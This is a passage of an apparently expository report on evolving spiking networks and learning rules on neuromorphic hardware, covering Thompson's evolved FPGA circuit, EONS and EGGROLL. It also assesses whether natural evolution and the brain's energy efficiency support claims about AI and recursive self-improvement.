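Evolutionary algorithms seem well suited to spiking chips. Spikes make backpropagation difficult, but an evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each candidate network, which it can get by running the network on the chip. Trials can take little energy or time, because some chips use only milliwatts and others run much faster than biological neurons. Because the score comes from the real device, the search automatically accounts for the chip's noise and coarse weights.

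Researchers have tried the combination in several forms, but mostly with tiny networks or in simulation.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported the first circuit evolved by testing every candidate on a reconfigurable chip (an FPGA). He gave a fuller account in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The chip was not neuromorphic, but the experiment shows what happens when evolution can use a device's physics.

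The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each of the chip's cells reacts within a few billionths of a second, far too fast to time such slow signals by itself. The evolutionary algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing the settings and connections of the 100 cells the circuit could use. For each string, a computer configured the chip, fed it half-second bursts of both signals and measured the output voltage. The fitness was the difference between the average voltages for the two signals. In earlier attempts, Thompson had checked only whether the output counted as a digital 0 or 1, and these failed because small improvements didn't raise the fitness.

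After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors. Thompson then held as many cells as possible at constant values and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Relying on such effects made the circuit compact but fragile. Its timing depended entirely on the electrical properties of its components, which change with temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C.

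The circuit also depended on its location on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into another part of the same chip, the previous best circuit scored about 7% lower. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and evolution restored perfect performance within 100 generations. Thompson suspected that other chips would cause similar problems, but he didn't test any. AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit was easier to trust because designers could check its logic.

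### Evolving small spiking networks

*Evolutionary Optimization for Neuromorphic Systems* (Schuman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2020) describes EONS, which evolves both the structure and the weights of spiking networks. It represents a network as a graph. Each neuron can have a threshold and a leak, and each connection a weight and a delay. The user specifies which values the chip allows, such as whole-number weights from −127 to 127.

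With the standard settings, each generation works as follows:

1. EONS scores 500 networks on the task, on a chip or in a simulator.
2. It copies the three best networks unchanged and adds some new random ones for variety.
3. It picks parents through small tournaments, which favour networks with higher scores.
4. It either copies a parent or divides the neurons and connections of two parents between two children.
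5. It mutates most of the children, usually with seven changes each. Of these changes, 54% alter a setting of a neuron or connection, 30% add or remove a connection, and 16% add or remove a neuron.

Schuman and her co-authors tested EONS on three small standard datasets for classifying irises, wines and breast tumours. Over 100 runs per dataset, its accuracy was comparable to three other methods. Only Whetstone, which trains networks with gradients, did better, and its results didn't include any accuracy lost in moving the network to a chip. Restricting the weights to as few as three bits made little difference to EONS. On a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft, its results varied widely from run to run.

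The evolved networks were tiny. The best one for wines had two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output), and the best one for tumours had one. Small networks suit small chips, but the search took 100 generations of 500 networks, which is a lot for networks this simple. *Co-Evolved Spiking Neural Network Ensembles via Marginal Contribution Fitness* (2026) explains that the number of possible networks grows faster than exponentially with the number of neurons, which limits the networks EONS can produce. One remedy is to evolve several small networks that work together. EONS is still used for small problems, and Nicholson, Young and colleagues (2025) used it to evolve sparse networks that classify time series with few false alarms.

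Evolution can also continue after deployment. Schuman, Young and colleagues (2021) combined simulated and real-world trials in *Real-Time Evolution and Deployment of Neuromorphic Computing at The Edge*, and their method did about as well as a search that tested everything in the real world. Maness's *Adaptive Evolution and Deployment of Neuromorphic Agents* describes a system that works out the current conditions, recreates them in simulation and evolves a new network there. Maness applied it to balancing a pole and controlling a combustion engine. Simulation reduces the need for slow or risky real trials, but it also moves much of the evolution off the neuromorphic chip.

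### Evolving the learning rule

EONS evolves networks, but evolution can also search for the rule by which a network learns. In *Evolving to learn* (2020), each candidate is a formula for changing a connection's weight:

Δw = η × f(signals available to the connection)

The step size η is fixed, and evolution searches for the formula f. Its input signals may include fading traces of recent spikes or a reward. One candidate might multiply a trace by the reward, and a mutation might replace the multiplication with addition. A formula's fitness depends on how well a spiking network using it learns several versions of a task. People can interpret the resulting formula, unlike a list of evolved weights. The published paper, *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks*, suggests that neuromorphic chips could speed up the search if they ran faster than real time and allowed flexible learning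 rules.

In *Neuromorphic Hardware Learns to Learn*, Bohnstingl, Scherr and colleagues (2019) had already run a similar search on such a chip, a 32-neuron prototype of BrainScaleS-2. Its analogue circuits run 1,000 times as fast as biological neurons. A small processor on the chip applied the learning rule and simulated the task, which avoided delays from an outside computer during a trial.

The task was to choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The two chances always added up to 1, so a loss on one machine was evidence in favour of the other. The learning rule was a small artificial neural network with five inputs, including the latest reward and whether the connection had caused the latest choice. An ordinary computer generated candidate weights for this rule, and the chip used the rule to learn a batch of 40 slot-machine problems. The rule's fitness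 was the average reward.

The search used the cross-entropy method, a close relative of evolution strategies (ES), which fits a bell curve to the best candidates and draws the next ones from it. On a different task, both the cross-entropy method and ES worked well despite the chip's noise, while a method based on a simple numerical estimate of the slope did not.

The new rule clearly beat a standard reinforcement learning rule that the researchers had tuned with the same method. It also matched the Gittins index, a classic strategy for such problems. But the researchers had calculated the index without accounting for the link between the two machines, so matching it doesn't show that the new rule was close to the best possible.

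This is the closest published work to evolving a better learning method on neuromorphic hardware. However, people designed the outer search, which stayed the same throughout, and the improved rule was not used to find later rules. No published system appears to use evolution on neuromorphic hardware to improve its own learning method repeatedly. The later paper *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* did the outer training in software and used the phase-change memory chip only for the final adaptation to each task.

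### EGGROLL on a spiking network

In September 2026, Patankar and Gowda applied EGGROLL, the faster form of ES, to a spiking network with about 149,000 weights. The network had 2,312 inputs, 64 neurons in the first layer and 10 in the second. It learned to recognise handwritten digits from N-MNIST, a dataset for spiking networks. They ran each method three times:

| Method | Average accuracy | Range over three runs | Seconds per generation |
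|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradients | 94.0% | 93.9–94.4% | 31.7 |
| Ordinary ES | 76.2% | 69.3–80.7% | 13.0 |
| EGGROLL, rank 1 | 78.8% | 78.1–79.3% | 3.4 |
| EGGROLL, rank 2 | 72.3% | 58.4–79.3% | 6.0 |
| EGGROLL, rank 4 | 79.2% | 78.7–79.9% | 5.8 |
| EGGROLL, rank 8 | 72.8% | 68.7–79.8% | 5.9 |

EGGROLL was faster than ordinary ES, but three runs are too few to tell which rank is best. Patankar and Gowda attribute the gap with surrogate gradients partly to a computing budget that allowed only 100 generations. That explanation is plausible and easy to test, since a rank 4 run took only about ten minutes.

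They describe the method as compatible with training on neuromorphic hardware, but they ran it on an ordinary GPU and did not measure energy use. EGGROLL's speed might not carry over to a chip that holds one network at a time, because such a chip can't test the whole population in one batch as a GPU does.

### What a combined loop would need

In *Evolutionary Mapping of Neural Networks to Spatial Accelerators*, Pierro, Timcheck and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary search that tested candidates on real Loihi 2 hardware. The search evolved a neural network's layout, meaning how many cores each layer used and where those cores were, and left its weights unchanged. After 125 trials, the network ran in 19.4 microseconds per step on average, 35.8% less than with the best standard layout. Faster layouts could count as degree 2 self-improvement if they helped developers build better AI, but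 the researchers didn't test this.

Each trial took about five seconds, although the 200 steps that the researchers timed needed only about six milliseconds in total. Most of the rest probably went into preparing the network and loading it onto the chip. Schuman and colleagues had met a similar problem with the original Loihi, where slow communication with the chip held EONS back. At five seconds per trial on a single chip, larger searches would take much longer:

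| Search | Trials | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 layout | 125 | 10 minutes |
| ES fine-tuning, 500 rounds with 30 copies | 15,000 | 21 hours |
| EONS with standard settings | 50,000 | 2.9 days |
| One round of EGGROLL pretraining, with 1,048,576 copies | 1,048,576 | 61 days |

A thousand chips working in parallel would cut the last figure to about an hour and a half, but pretraining needs many rounds, and larger networks would take longer to load. Some chips also can't run a trial faster than real time. *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes training with one such chip, DYNAP-SE, which takes half a second to process a half-second recording.

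One way to save time is to avoid reloading the weights. *Event-triggered Implicit Perturbation for Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of Spiking Transformers* (Lei, Katti and colleagues, 2026) presents a circuit for a method that, like ES, compares mirrored pairs of noisy copies. On a chip that calculates inside its memory, each pair normally requires rewriting all the weights three times, to add the noise, reverse it and restore the original values. The new circuit leaves the weights unchanged and adds the effect of the noise to the output, as EGGROLL does on a GPU. It also generates noise only for the parts of the memory that receive spikes. In simulated training, a spiking image classifier reached 76.4% accuracy with the circuit's random numbers and 76.5% with numbers generated in software. The researchers calculate that the circuit would cut the energy used to add noise by 17–54%, but they have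 only produced a detailed layout of the chip and have not manufactured it.

Avoiding rewrites would also reduce wear. If a single memristor array tested every copy in one round of EGGROLL pretraining, it would need nearly 1.6 million rewrites, more than the 1.5 million pulses in the endurance test by Renaudineau and colleagues.

Differences between chips are another obstacle, especially for analogue hardware. A network trained on a simulated chip may lose accuracy on a real one, and a network evolved on one chip may come to depend on that chip's quirks, as Thompson's circuit did. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would take no longer if the chips ran in parallel, but it would require ten times as many chips. Schuman and colleagues evolved smaller and more resilient networks by adding random variation to the connections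 when calculating fitness.

Network size may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, trained networks by making small random changes and measuring the effect on the error. In numerical experiments, the method matched backpropagation's accuracy for networks with up to about a million weights. Estimating the slope accurately took longer in larger networks, but reaching a given accuracy often took less time. This fits the finding that ES can fine-tune language models with only 30 copies. Still, a million weights is less than a hundredth of the number in the language model that ran on 24 Loihi 2 chips.

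Even a chip that met all these requirements would only train networks faster. For recursive self-improvement, those networks would also have to improve the next search, for example by proposing more useful changes than EONS's random mutations. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, language models propose the changes, and no one has yet shown that evolution on a neuromorphic chip can train a model that can do this.

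## Do natural evolution and the brain show that the claims can be met?

Sakana AI and Recursive Superintelligence both support their plans by citing natural evolution, which produced human intelligence. Neuromorphic engineers have long cited the brain, which runs on only about 20 watts. Both facts are true, but it is less clear what engineers can learn from them about evolutionary algorithms or brain-inspired chips.

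### The argument from evolution

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) argues from the premises that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI within centuries. He concludes that such AI will arrive unless something like a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. The second premise is plausible because evolution works without foresight, while engineers can plan ahead and so should be faster.

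Chalmers thinks this makes a reasonable initial case, but he lists possible objections. For example, evolution might have depended on a history too complex to reproduce, or on an enormous amount of luck.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two conclusions that people draw from evolution's success. The first is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to build, whatever method engineers use. The second is that evolutionary algorithms would produce it on fast enough computers. Only the second supports the popular claim about evolutionary algorithms, and it needs an extra premise about computing power. Both assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

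### The selection effect

Human existence is poor evidence for that assumption. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose 10 people are created if a coin lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a separate room. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from the people who exist. You would have found yourself in a room either way, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, you favour hypotheses with more observers, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads.

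The self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that many times more planets would then have people like us. Few facts about biology could outweigh such a factor, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that some readers will object to settling an empirical question this way. The assumption also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, provided this had any chance of being true beforehand.

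### What evidence survives

Under the self-sampling assumption, other lines of animals that became clever are useful evidence, because the selection effect guarantees only that one line led to us. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities separately from our ancestors. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal was therefore probably not a freak event.

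This evidence does not show that the evolution of nervous systems or the final step to human-level intelligence was likely. The common ancestor already had a nervous system, and Shulman and Bostrom count nervous systems as having evolved only once, so that step could have taken extraordinary luck. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented this by occupying the niche first.

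Timing provides another clue. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share that get there as early as Earth did is therefore about

(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ

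That comes to 80% for one hard step and 22% for seven. For 100 steps it is less than one in a billion, so our history can't have contained hundreds of hard steps. By similar reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

But timing limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. A step that normally takes 10 billion years and one that normally takes 10 trillion will appear to have taken about the same time on planets where both happened before the habitable period ended. The physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare, because if it usually evolved quickly, we should not find ourselves so late in Earth's habitable period.

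Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", a judgement that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats. This seems right for the general conclusion that capable AI is possible. If the hardest step was the origin of life, for example, that matters little to engineers, who don't have to create cells. Language models that match people on many tasks are now more direct evidence for the same conclusion. But developers built those models with backpropagation, so their success doesn't show that evolutionary algorithms could have produced them.

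### What evolution's search cost

To repeat evolution's search on a computer, engineers would need an enormous amount of computation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She assumed that most of the computation in nervous systems took place in tiny animals like nematode worms:

- About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, each performing about 10⁴ operations (additions or multiplications) a second. Together that makes 10²⁵ a second.
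- Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, or several hundred million years.
- Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra says that she did not investigate these inputs thoroughly. In an unfinished draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt worked from energy instead of counting animals and got upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰. Shulman and Bostrom's earlier estimate was much less precise. They calculated that replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending mainly on how detailed the simulated neurons were. That adds up to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over the year.

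The largest training run with a published estimate is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, using a database from the research institute Epoch AI. A larger run may exist, because the database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest. Cotra's estimate for evolution is about 100 trillion times the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

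The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that pace it would reach 10⁴¹ operations in 22 years, but energy limits would stop the growth first. An H100 GPU performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 700 watts. On such chips, 10⁴¹ operations would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 13,000 years.

The amount of computation needed could be even larger. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the estimate covers the animals' neurons but not their environment, which a computer would also have to simulate. This might add many orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this problem and thought that a simple artificial environment, designed to reward reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature.

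There are also good reasons to expect the search to need less computation than evolution did. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as defences against parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Engineers could avoid this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra's estimate is 14 orders of magnitude above the computation used for GPT-6 Astra. A saving of 10 would still leave the search needing 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-6 Astra, while a saving of 25 would make the amount trivial.

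### Starting from a trained model

Search guided by a language model avoids most of evolution's blind trials. AlphaEvolve can succeed with only thousands of candidate programs because its model has already learned from human code which changes tend to work. An estimate of 10⁴¹ operations is therefore not realistic for the computation such a system needs.

However, somebody has to train the model first. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and the age of 32, so training GPT-6 Astra took about 940 times as many. The training text also came from people, whose brains are a product of evolution. A search that starts from such a model therefore builds on the results of natural evolution rather than reproducing them. If it produced a more intelligent system, much of that success would be due to the earlier training.

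Better training methods have also reduced the compute needed to train AI, without drawing on evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s and now seems too late, to algorithms. They became about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected a yearly gain of about 30%.

### Watts and words

The usual argument from the brain compares its 20 watts with the hundreds of watts that one GPU draws. In *More than MACs*, a review of neuromorphic engineering, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) objects that power is the wrong measure. A watt is a joule per second, so it doesn't account for how much work the system does in that second. A fair comparison needs the energy per unit of work.

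Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy that people and language models use per word. The brain runs on 20 watts, or 1,200 joules a minute, and people talk at about 200 words a minute, so each word takes about 6 joules. For language models, he took published measurements of 12 models on recent NVIDIA GPUs and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people did.

The result depends on the GPU serving many users at once. A rough calculation for Llama 3 8B shows how much. It assumes that an H100 draws its full 700 watts and reads from memory at its maximum speed:

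| What the estimate counts | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Person talking, brain only | 6 |
| Person talking, whole body at 100 watts | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B on an H100, one user | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B on an H100, 64 users | 0.33 |

The GPU and the brain use about the same amount of energy with one user, but with 64 users the GPU uses about one eighteenth as much as the brain. Real systems are less efficient than these ideal figures, and data centres also need power for cooling and other equipment.

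Measured by individual operations, the brain is more energy-efficient than most of the 170 AI chips in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp cites. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and an average neuron fires about 0.7 times a second. It uses 20 watts, so it performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the chips fall below the lower figure, though some that use low-precision numbers reach it. Olin-Ammentorp admits that treating a synapse as a single multiplication is crude.

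### Counting quality, training and upbringing

A word of small talk is less valuable than a word of a correct proof, and the energy per word depends on how much reasoning goes into it. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 200-word answer. At two tokens per word, it generates 26 times as many tokens as the answer contains, and its energy use for 64 users rises from 0.33 to about 8.6 joules per word. A person who spends an hour on the same answer uses 72,000 joules in the brain alone, or 360 per word. Comparing these figures is of little use if only one of the answers is right. Energy per correct answer on the same task would be a better measure, but Olin-Ammentorp's comparison doesn't provide it.

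For learning, Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy used by the whole body, because people learn by moving and using their senses. At 100 watts, a body uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, roughly what it takes to train a model with 10 billion weights. Training larger models can take thousands of megawatt-hours.

The more words a learner goes on to produce, the less energy its learning adds to each one. Suppose a person produces 10,000 words a day for 40 years, or 146 million in total. Their upbringing then adds about 540 joules per word. If training a model takes 10 gigawatt-hours and its copies write 10 trillion words, training adds only 3.6 joules per word. If the model wrote only as many words as the person, training would add about 250,000 joules to each. With these invented figures, the model's training adds less energy per word than the person's upbringing only after the model has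 written about 67 billion words.

The brain also learns from far less material. Cotra calculates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. She adds that babies may be born with expectations about faces, language and physics, in which case part of what they know comes from evolution. Counting evolution's contribution would make the brain look much less efficient, but a model trained on human writing benefits from that contribution too.

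Olin-Ammentorp thinks the brain's most useful lessons concern memory and learning, not more efficient arithmetic. By his estimate, the brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest chip in the survey holds 0.288 terabytes. The brain also responds quickly without processing many requests together, and it can immediately use what it learns. Chips with these abilities would be most valuable outside data centres, for example in robots that have to react to a changing environment on limited power.

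### What an existence proof shows

Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and the roboticist Hans Moravec used them as an analogy for AI. But aircraft don't flap their wings, and critics of brain-inspired computing compare it to gluing feathers onto an aeroplane. Olin-Ammentorp replies that imitating nature can still help where existing machines do badly. For example, no aeroplane could replace carrier pigeons for delivering small parcels until engineers developed drones.

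An existence proof shows that a result is possible, but not which features produced it or whether copying a few of them is a practical way to reproduce it. The brain combines spikes with dense memory, chemical signals and thousands of types of neuron, so its low power use doesn't show that a chip that uses spikes will be efficient. Chalmers likewise says his argument doesn't establish how people will first create human-level AI. He lists artificial evolution among the possibilities, with brain emulation, direct programming and machine learning.

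The biological examples are even weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement. Chalmers suggests evolution might count as an indirect case, since less intelligent animals gave rise to more intelligent ones. But those animals did not design their offspring, and becoming more intelligent did not make them better at producing intelligent descendants in the way Good's argument requires. People can learn throughout their lives, but they can't yet redesign the brain that does the learning. A perfect copy of the brain would not be enough for recursive self-improvement either, because making an emulation more accurate doesn't keep making it more intelligent, as Chalmers points out.
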